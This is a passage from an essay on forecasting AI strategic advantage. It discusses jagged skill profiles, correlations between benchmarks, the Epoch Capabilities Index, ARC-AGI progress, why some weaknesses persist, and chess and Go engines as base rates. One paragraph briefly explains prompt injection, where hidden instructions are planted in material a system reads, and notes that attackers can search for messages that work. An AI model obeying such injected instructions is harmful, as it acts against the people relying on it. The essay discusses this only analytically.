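Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with people who have no tools, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But a tool can change what a test measures. For example, a history test measures search instead of memory if the system can search the internet.

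For a fair comparison, the people in the baseline need the same tools as the AI system. An AI system with a calculator is far better than an unaided person at multiplying ten-digit numbers, but that lead disappears once the person has a calculator too. When measuring strategic advantage, the people's tools should include AI products, as in the business contests.

Better software around a model can also make its skill profile more even without changing the model. If a new harness had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the visual puzzles from 41% to 75%, the model's J would have fallen from 1.50 to 0.76. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by even more, which suggests a jump of this size is realistic.

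Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such gains. They call it a "capability contortion" when a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness, such as rereading a very long record of its work because it can't store new memories. They argue that this is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That is a good reason not to credit the model with a memory, but a forecaster of strategic advantage cares about results, so a workaround should count if it lasts as long as the goal requires. An hour-long test can't show that a workaround will last through a year-long plan.

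The profile is therefore worth measuring twice, once for the model alone and once with all its tools. The difference shows which skills depend on the tools. A capable opponent may try to undermine those skills, for instance by cutting off the system's internet access or planting false information where it will search.

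## Test whether skills rise together

Any skill profile will have gaps, because there are few good tests of skills like negotiation or planning over years. If AI skills rise and fall together, a forecaster can fill some of these gaps using the skills that have been tested. High scores in mathematics and coding would then be evidence that a model also negotiates well, and progress on measured skills would predict progress on unmeasured ones. If skills move separately, the forecaster can fill each gap only when someone tests that skill.

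### Correlation and the general factor

The simplest check is to correlate test scores across models. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the correlation between the tests is above 0. It reaches 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A rank correlation compares only how the two tests order the models, so it reaches 1 when the orders are identical.

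Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations for every pair among 17 benchmarks (15 according to its description of the analysis). The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so models' rankings agreed only slightly less across categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so their individual correlations are rough.

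Dozens of correlations are hard to take in at once, so researchers summarise them with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models, called the first component. The second component captures the most of what remains. Researchers call the first component a general factor when every test has a positive weight in it and it accounts for a large share of the variation. What counts as a large share depends on the number of tests. If many models took completely unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 50% of the variation with two tests, or about 20% with five.

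The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether a single mental capacity causes the pattern, and the same dispute applies to AI.

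### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a general factor and estimates each model's position on it. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, on which researchers can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical procedure estimates every C, D and α together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 fixes the scale, which is otherwise arbitrary. The scale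 has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

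Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in about two and a half years on WeirdML. Two skills can therefore depend entirely on one factor and still reach a required level well over a year apart.

The formula fits real scores well but not perfectly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. That figure covers scores used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well a general factor predicts new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving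 images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### Predicting scores nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the table empty, and found that two factors gave the most accurate predictions. When they hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the rest of the table, half of the estimates were within about 4.6 percentage points of the actual scores.

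They also simulated the release of a new model, using data only from models released earlier. Across 27 models, the median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 when they revealed five and 2.6 when they revealed ten. The last two figures overstate the method's accuracy, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten would automatically make almost half of the errors zero.

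This is good evidence that a forecaster can fill in a missing score, but only on a test that other models have taken, because the method uses those models' results to estimate how the test relates to the rest. It can't estimate skill at building coalitions if nobody has a test for it.

Some benchmarks come closer to strategic action than exam questions do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step use of software, alongside eight others. Among the 96 of 421 model configurations that had scores on all twelve, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, and two failed, including the hypothesis that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor.

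The predictive test passed, but only with some statistical methods. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven tests. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in economic scores, and a three-factor summary raised this to 81%. The three-factor summary beat the average with both linear methods but did worse with two decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall. For a forecaster, the 77% matters more than the disputed four points, because it means a single average accounted for most of the variation even on tests of practical work.

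### The release-date problem

Newer models usually beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills look connected. Suppose that twelve invented models have these scores on skills A and B:

| Release year | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) | Model 3 (A, B) | Model 4 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 |
| 2025 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
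| 2026 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 50 | 70, 70 |

Within each year the correlation is exactly 0, because models that are good at A are no better at B than that year's other models. But the average scores on both A and B rise by 20 points a year, so the correlation across all twelve models is 0.73, and the first component accounts for 86% of the variation. The rank correlation is 0.74, about the same as the median Epoch AI found for real benchmarks.

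The mistake leads to wrong forecasts when the trends diverge. If developers stop working on B after 2026, the average for A might reach 80 in 2027 while B stays at 60. A forecaster who relied on the correlation would have expected B to reach 80 as well.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

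Allowing for release dates weakens the real correlations but doesn't remove them. Krakauer subtracted the steady upward trend from each of five benchmarks, using 19 models with scores on all five. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variation in economic scores without any test results. A similar date adjustment cut the leading factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points just missed the pass mark of 15, so this was Zhu's other failed hypothesis. The near miss means little because the 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33.

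### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G"

The fall in Krakauer's title is in how much of the variation among models the general factor explains. The models' own scores on that factor kept rising. Krakauer used four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, and analysed each release period separately:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
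|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Each of the first two periods is short, so release dates can't explain much of the drop between them. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation. In 2023 companies were mostly building larger versions of the same kind of model. Later they began training some models to reason at length and others to use tools or write code.

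The last figure is very weak evidence. Krakauer also shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, which removes any real relationship between tests. About one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component of 64% or more, and such results are more likely to occur by chance with four models than with seven. No second factor passed the statistical test in any period with enough models to run it.

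Lower correlations could also have a cause other than specialisation. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between their scores shrink and small errors matter more, which lowers correlations even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before. The data also stop in December 2025, so they include no models from 2026.

### One underlying ability or many separate efforts

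The general factor looks weaker with a broader set of tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variation in scores. A second component has borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at working through long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models.

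The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. But in mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, closer than earlier models were.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but companies invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claude's profile is mild evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional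 at mathematics.

Comparing models released in the same month wouldn't show whether skills are linked. A rich company can pay for better coding and better mathematics at the same time, and its models would then beat a poorer rival's at both, even if the skills were unrelated. Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one public leaderboard's scores appeared to stand in for model size. Greater size may well cause real improvements in many skills, but a forecaster would still need to know whether the next increase will improve the particular skill in question.

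A better experiment would test models on an unusual skill that developers hadn't trained them for, then check whether the general factor predicted their scores. Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make skills look less connected than they are.

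If the deep explanation is right, models may get better at strategic skills such as negotiation as a by-product of progress elsewhere, but if the contingent one is right, somebody has to build and fund training tasks for those skills.

### Correlation between models and the gap to people

A correlation between two skills across models doesn't show how the models compare with people, even when it is perfect. Suppose three successive models beat the average person by 10, 20 and 30 points in mathematics but trail by 60, 50 and 40 points in judging pictures. The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, yet every model is 70 points worse at judging pictures than at mathematics, relative to people. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score on one test never changes a correlation, so the analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share. The jaggedness index can detect it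 because it uses human scores.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found both patterns together in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They confirmed a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes needlessly. When the boxes were shown only as images, eleven people averaged 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one, while models' scores ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when the images came with text.

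Models that scored higher on the standard benchmarks also tended to do better on the new tests, but many still trailed people on images. Newer models have replaced these ten, but GPT-6 Astra's results on visual questions suggest that a model with high general ability can still do much worse than people.

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models only with one another, so no score on it marks human level in every skill. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for subjects such as mathematics, but these don't measure jaggedness because Epoch AI rescales each subject to match the general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The rescaling hides whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering.

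### What a general score supports

A general score is most useful for estimating how a model would do on an existing test it hasn't taken, but the estimate still needs a margin of error. If the score accounts for 77% of the variation in results on that test, the remaining spread is √(1 − 0.77), or about 48% of the original. On a negotiation test where models' results have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would then be about 10 points. It would be about 14 points if the estimate came from a single other test whose correlation with the negotiation test is 0.73.

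To say whether the model beats people at negotiating, the forecaster also needs human results on that test.

The forecast for a strategic skill that has no test depends mainly on how likely the deep explanation is. In the earlier example of five weak skills, the chance of having all five within three years was 80% if one ability drove them and about 33% if each faced a separate obstacle. A forecaster who finds the two explanations equally likely should say about 56%. That estimate should move towards 80% if models' results on a new strategic skill they weren't trained on closely followed their general scores, even among models of similar age and size.

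## Judge which weaknesses will close and which will last

If each weak skill has its own obstacle, the forecast depends on what those obstacles are and whether anyone can remove them. Toner attributes these weaknesses to hard-to-verify results, missing context, adversaries and physical work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consulting experiment, also attributes them to models' lack of lasting memory of new experience in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*.

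### Why a weakness might last

Developers now teach many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, explains that this works well in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked and code can be tested. It works less well in creative writing or philosophy, where no one can define a good answer as precisely. Toner's examples of such tasks are business strategy, event planning and arranging a summer of camps for several children. Arranging camps doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to write a scoring rule for a plan that has to fit dates, reviews and the children's friends.

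The results of a business strategy also arrive years later and depend partly on luck. Suppose a good strategy succeeds 60% of the time and a mediocre one 50%. An experimenter would have to try each one nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A model can attempt a short coding problem that many times in an afternoon, but no company can run 400 five-year plans. Simulated companies give faster feedback, but a model trained on them may learn the simulator's quirks.

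Models fail in a different way when they lack context. A model can use only what it learned in training and what fits in its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once. A code base is ideal because it is already text. Toner contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown University. The colleague has to know how several awkward portals work, which guidance documents are out of date, who can approve an exception, and whether to email or call that person. Some of this exists only in people's heads, and some depends on their goodwill. A system built to learn this work would probably have to start again at the next university.

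Rare errors matter more when an opponent is looking for them. Suppose a system mishandles 1% of the messages it receives. An ordinary user will run into the problem about once in every 100 messages, but an attacker who tries 300 different messages has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. Toner points to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the system will read, as a continuing obstacle to the wide use of AI agents. This is a much greater danger to an army than to a research team using AI in its own laboratory. Strategic contests always involve capable opponents, so the obstacle applies to almost every skill those contests require.

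Data on physical work is scarce because the internet records comparatively little of what happens in the physical world. Physical attempts are also slow and sometimes break things, which makes reinforcement learning harder. Toner argues that the data shortage also affects work that looks purely mental. Her husband, a chemist, builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another. A senior scientist could in theory have advised him by video call, but that advice would have drawn on decades of handling equipment. Some physical research is easier to automate, and automated laboratories can already mix and measure some new materials.

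When developers train a model on new material, it tends to forget some of what it had learned before. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) describe this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. One workaround is to have the model keep notes. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model to build an agent that plays the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The agent tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Without training on the test games, it scored 75.56% within a nine-hour limit. Notes can therefore replace memory for some hours, but a strategist may need to remember years of dealings with the same rivals.

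### Reverse salients

Companies can see these weaknesses too, and they have the money to work on them. Mollick borrows an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Hughes called such a problem a reverse salient, a military term for part of an advancing front that has fallen behind. When everything else is ready, solving that one problem brings unusually large gains, so developers concentrate on it and the weakness may close suddenly. According to Mollick, AI's mathematical ability improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier.

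His main example is presentation slides. By late 2025, models could summarise a book well, but they made slides by writing code to draw them, and the slides were rather dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could then draw each slide as a single picture in almost any style. A forecaster who tracked only how well models wrote slide code would have missed this improvement, because it came from image generation. Users could not yet edit the pictures, so the weakness had not closed completely.

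The idea explains why a weakness might close suddenly, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict which one will close next. Mollick's candidates are memory, real-time learning and physical action, which are also among the weaknesses that might last longest. To close a weakness, developers need a workable method as well as a motive. Some obstacles are also outside the model. AI may find promising drugs faster, but researchers still have to recruit and monitor patients for clinical trials, and more training won't shorten that process.

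### What happened to four hard tests

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that people who expect AI to improve only at what it already does well ignore recent history. AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and couldn't write code autonomously until 2025. Four well-known tests support the argument.

| Test | What it asks | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
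|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools |
| ARC-AGI-1 | short visual puzzles | 5% (2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | harder puzzles of the same kind | under 5% (March 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | games without instructions | 0.51% (March 2026) | 100%, or 81.2% with the standard harness |

The early figure for Humanity's Last Exam is the best score in the paper of that name (Phan et al., 2025). The later one is the score Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gain is about 66 points in 22 months, or three points a month, though tools may account for part of it.

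ARC-AGI-1 shows how badly a slow trend can mislead. Its creator, François Chollet, said that AI took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). At that pace, models would have needed another 64 years to reach 85%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% before the end of 2024, using a very large amount of computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* attributes the jump to new ideas and argues that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced it. The new idea was to have the model reason at length before answering.

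Specialised systems had provided some warning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that a program searching through combinations of handwritten rules scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020. By 2024, systems that trained further during the test had reached 53.5%, while GPT-4o scored 5%. The pattern was similar on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 the best ordinary model scored 37.6%, while a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers scored 54%, at about $30 a puzzle. By July 2026 an ordinary model, GPT-5.6, had reached 92.5%.

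Models beat ARC-AGI-3 fastest of all, in a little over five months. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The two models could often tell what a single action did but misunderstood how the whole game worked.

Part of that weakness was in the software around the models. The Decoder reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. Keeping the reasoning and summarising older material tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6's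 score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model. The second figure is slightly inflated because the team reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Even so, GPT-5.6 already had most of the necessary skill a month before GPT-6 Astra.

These results also contradicted predictions of lasting weaknesses. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a game, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. In a July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues listed solving novel problems among people's decisive advantages and cited ARC-AGI-2 as evidence. People had succeeded in 62% of attempts at its puzzles, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 89.2% in June.

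However, all four tests have exact scoring, and none involves an opponent, physical work or more than a few hours of memory. On Toner's account, weaknesses of this kind should also close first. The tests are strong evidence against the claim that AI only gets better at its existing strengths, but weak evidence about progress in negotiation or five-year planning.

### Weaknesses that have stayed open

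Physical skill is the clearest case. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 is what one would expect if the obstacle is a lack of physical data and practice. Still, according to Philosophical Multicore, it would not be surprising if robot electricians outperformed the best human ones by 2029.

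None of the five causes explains weak visual judgment well, so the list must be incomplete. Toner notes that the best models of 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level science questions right but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra still trailed people by about 40 points on questions about everyday images and videos. Developers can check the answers to such questions, the picture contains all the context, and nobody is trying to cause mistakes. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 partly by turning each game into compact symbols, which is harder to do with a street scene.

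### A closed weakness or a trained-for test

A high score may mean only that developers trained a model for the test. ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of this while checking Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but couldn't tell whether the developers had intended this or how much it had helped.

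Keeping test questions private does not stop developers from training models for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning. If the developer repeats this millions of times, the training covers almost everything the private questions might test. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so a model with internet search might find the answers. Open mathematical problems avoid this because they had no known answers when AI solved them.

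The best way to check whether training has closed a weakness is a new test that requires the same skill in a different form. Suppose a model's score on an old negotiation test rises from 20% to 90% after a year of training, but its score on a new test rises only from 20% to 35%. Only about a fifth of the gain (15 of 70 points) carried over, so most of it was specific to the old test.

Forecasters can apply the same check to famous individual failures. Metz describes how several chatbots advised a software engineer who needed to take a car to a repair shop 50 metres away to walk there. A correct answer now would be weak evidence of improvement, because developers have had time to train on that question. Asking about a bicycle with a flat tyre or a boat due at a marina would be a better test.

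By this standard, the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 looks mostly real but narrow. The scored games are new to the models, and Frieder's agent did well without training on them. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next version, due in early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas. A high score at launch would suggest that the skills behind ARC-AGI-3 are broad, and another start near zero that they are not.

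### Sorting the weak skills

A forecaster can sort the weak skills in a profile by how likely each is to reach the level the goal requires within two years. Two years is a sensible horizon because Margondai and colleagues found that when AI caught up with experts, it usually took one to two years. The forecaster can label a weakness "likely to close soon" if the chance is at least 75%, "likely to persist" if it is below 25%, and "uncertain" if it is in between.

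1. Check that the weakness is in the model. Repeat the test with the best available software and the same access that a person would have. In a study that Mollick describes, GPT-4.1 reproduced 12 medical reviews in two days but had no way to email researchers for unpublished data. An email account might fix that.
2. Count how many of the five causes apply. With none, call the skill likely to close soon. With one, call it uncertain, and with two or more, likely to persist. This is only a starting point, since one severe obstacle can matter more than two mild ones.
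3. Adjust for the record. Move the skill one group towards closing if scores on new questions are rising fast, or if a specialised system already does well enough. Move it one group the other way if the weakness has survived more than a year of serious effort.

Applied to some of the skills discussed so far, the procedure gives these results:

| Weak skill | Group | Reason | Evidence that would move it |
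|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering what it learns during a task of several hours | Likely to close soon | Notes already work on ARC-AGI-3 | Results get much worse as notes accumulate |
| Judging everyday images | Uncertain | No listed cause applies, but the weakness has lasted since 2024 | A 20-point gain on new questions, or another year without one |
| Negotiating with someone who tries to mislead it | Uncertain | The opponent adapts | Experts fail to find a reliable trick in months of trying, or old tricks still work on new models |
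| Administration within one organisation | Uncertain | Much of the context is unwritten | One system works at several organisations without special preparation |
| Planning and adapting over years | Likely to persist | Late and noisy results, unwritten context, no lasting memory | Training in simulations improves results in real organisations |
| Improvised laboratory work | Likely to persist | Physical work, unwritten know-how | Robots succeed in laboratories they have not seen before |

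The 20-point threshold is a judgment, and a forecaster should set it before seeing the next results. The gaps in the bottom two skills should still get perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of closing within two years, because experts have been too confident before about what AI would not learn. The ARC tests alone don't justify a much higher estimate, since developers could easily get exact feedback on those tests, and neither skill offers that.

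## Use the history of game engines as a base rate

The two-year horizon above comes from recent tests. Games have a much longer record, because programmers have worked on chess and draughts since the 1950s. In several games, AI started at about the level of a human beginner and eventually matched or beat the best players. A forecaster can use the time this took as a base rate (how often or how fast something happened in similar past cases), then adjust it for what is different now.

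### How Elo ratings work

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The formula below turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

> expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The best engines are rated about 3700 and the best human player about 2840. That 860-point lead gives the engines an expected score of 99.3%, so the human could expect less than one point from 100 games.

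After each game the winner takes rating points from the loser, and more of them if the win was unexpected. Ratings therefore only compare players within the same pool. Engines now play mostly against other engines, so their 860-point lead over people is a rough estimate. The formula also puts strength on a single scale, so it predicts that anyone who usually beats the world champion will easily beat an amateur.

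### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing at about 49 years. A program played at roughly 800 in 1957, and in 2006 an engine called Rybka reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time. The average gain was about 43 points a year. Other games took a few decades as well:

| Game | Beginner level | Endpoint | Years |
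|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006: Rybka's rating passes the best human rating | about 49 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20 |

The starting dates are uncertain. The 800 rating comes from a diagram by Hans Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

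The chess figure also depends on the choice of endpoint. It falls from 49 years to 40 if the endpoint is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. But Deep Blue won that six-game match by only 3½ points to 2½. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning such a match, so the result doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Rybka's lead over Kasparov's rating was also small, with an expected score of 57%. By September 2008 a newer version had a rating of 3238, which raised the expected score to 90%. The crossing therefore took 40, 49 or 51 years, depending on whether the standard is winning one match, having a slightly higher rating or winning most of the time.

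The best evidence for Go is indirect. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that an October version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 360 points, so if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

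The other two endpoints fall short of superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) explains that Chinook became champion because Marion Tinsley withdrew with cancer after six draws. In StarCraft, a war game played in real time, AlphaStar beat a professional called MaNa 5–0, but MaNa had apparently finished only 13th in that year's championship circuit (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa judged this complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

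A long record of games is much better evidence than a single match. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) entered an agent on the public ladder of an online strategy game and recalculated the ratings from 173,776 games among 14,616 players. The agent came first under every rating system and setting and was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans.

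### The pace of progress

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed people. The best rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. Over the same period the human record rose by only 31 points, to 2882, even though players were learning from engines. This is evidence against the hope that better training tools will let people improve fast enough to stay ahead of AI.

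Go progressed in larger steps. *Learning to Play* (2026) sorts Go programs into three generations. Programs with handwritten rules of thumb reached the level of a medium amateur. Programs that sampled many possible continuations at random became strong amateurs, and AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and became superhuman. A forecaster who extended the trend of either earlier generation would have predicted superhuman play much later than it arrived. Extending the trend would also have misled forecasters on ARC-AGI-1, where models made very little progress for four years until a new method arrived.

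General models have crossed parts of the human range much faster. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used technical and scientific benchmarks to place groups of people and AI models on the same scale. The best models passed the average human in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025, so moving from average to expert took about three years. At 43 points a year, a chess engine would have needed about 16 years to go from an average player to a professional.

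These dates rest on only two to four human scores for most groups. The lab also excluded eight of 38 benchmarks because people and AI find different things hard on them. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the experts. The three-year figure therefore describes skills on which AI's strengths and weaknesses already resembled ours, and is little evidence about weaknesses such as visual judgment.

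The lab projected that models would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The strongest model in its data was GPT-5. The projection already looks too slow for mathematics, because GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026. For comparison, 40 experts and exceptional undergraduates working in teams together solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours.

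So the number of years in the old games is a poor guide to how long a crossing takes now. The share of the crossing that remained after the first famous win may be more useful. In chess, nine of the 49 years, or about 18%, came after Deep Blue's match. In Go, AlphaGo first beat a leading champion in March 2016, with about 5% of the crossing left. The version that was probably better than Ke Jie came about a year and a half later. If a future crossing takes three years, those shares would leave two to seven months between the first famous win and a reliable lead. Two games can't support a precise estimate, but they suggest that it would be risky to wait for a famous win before starting to prepare.

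The list of games also can't show how often progress stalls, because it includes only games in which AI reached the top or came close.

### Skills that stayed in their game

A superhuman chess engine is useful for forecasting general strategic advantage only if its skill carries over to other tasks, and Deep Blue's did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classes it as an early example of superhuman performance at a single task. Deep Blue could not play Go, and AI needed another 20 years and a different method to beat the top Go player.

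AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, came closer to generality. Starting from only the rules, it used self-play to become superhuman at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. DeepMind used this same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that played chess at a rating of nearly 3500 could not play Go. This resembles the "contingent" explanation of the general factor, in which each ability needs its own work but developers can repeat that work quickly.

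Some of the skill carried over to people. In its 2016 match, AlphaGo played "Move 37", which went against centuries of accepted wisdom and, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), opened up new strategies to human players. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and found that players have kept positions tense and unresolved for longer since AlphaGo's breakthrough. They interpret this as people learning to handle more complexity.

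### Cicero, a planner that could negotiate

Meta's Cicero (2022) is the clearest case of engineers deliberately combining two skills. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each running a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, but a player is unlikely to win without allies.

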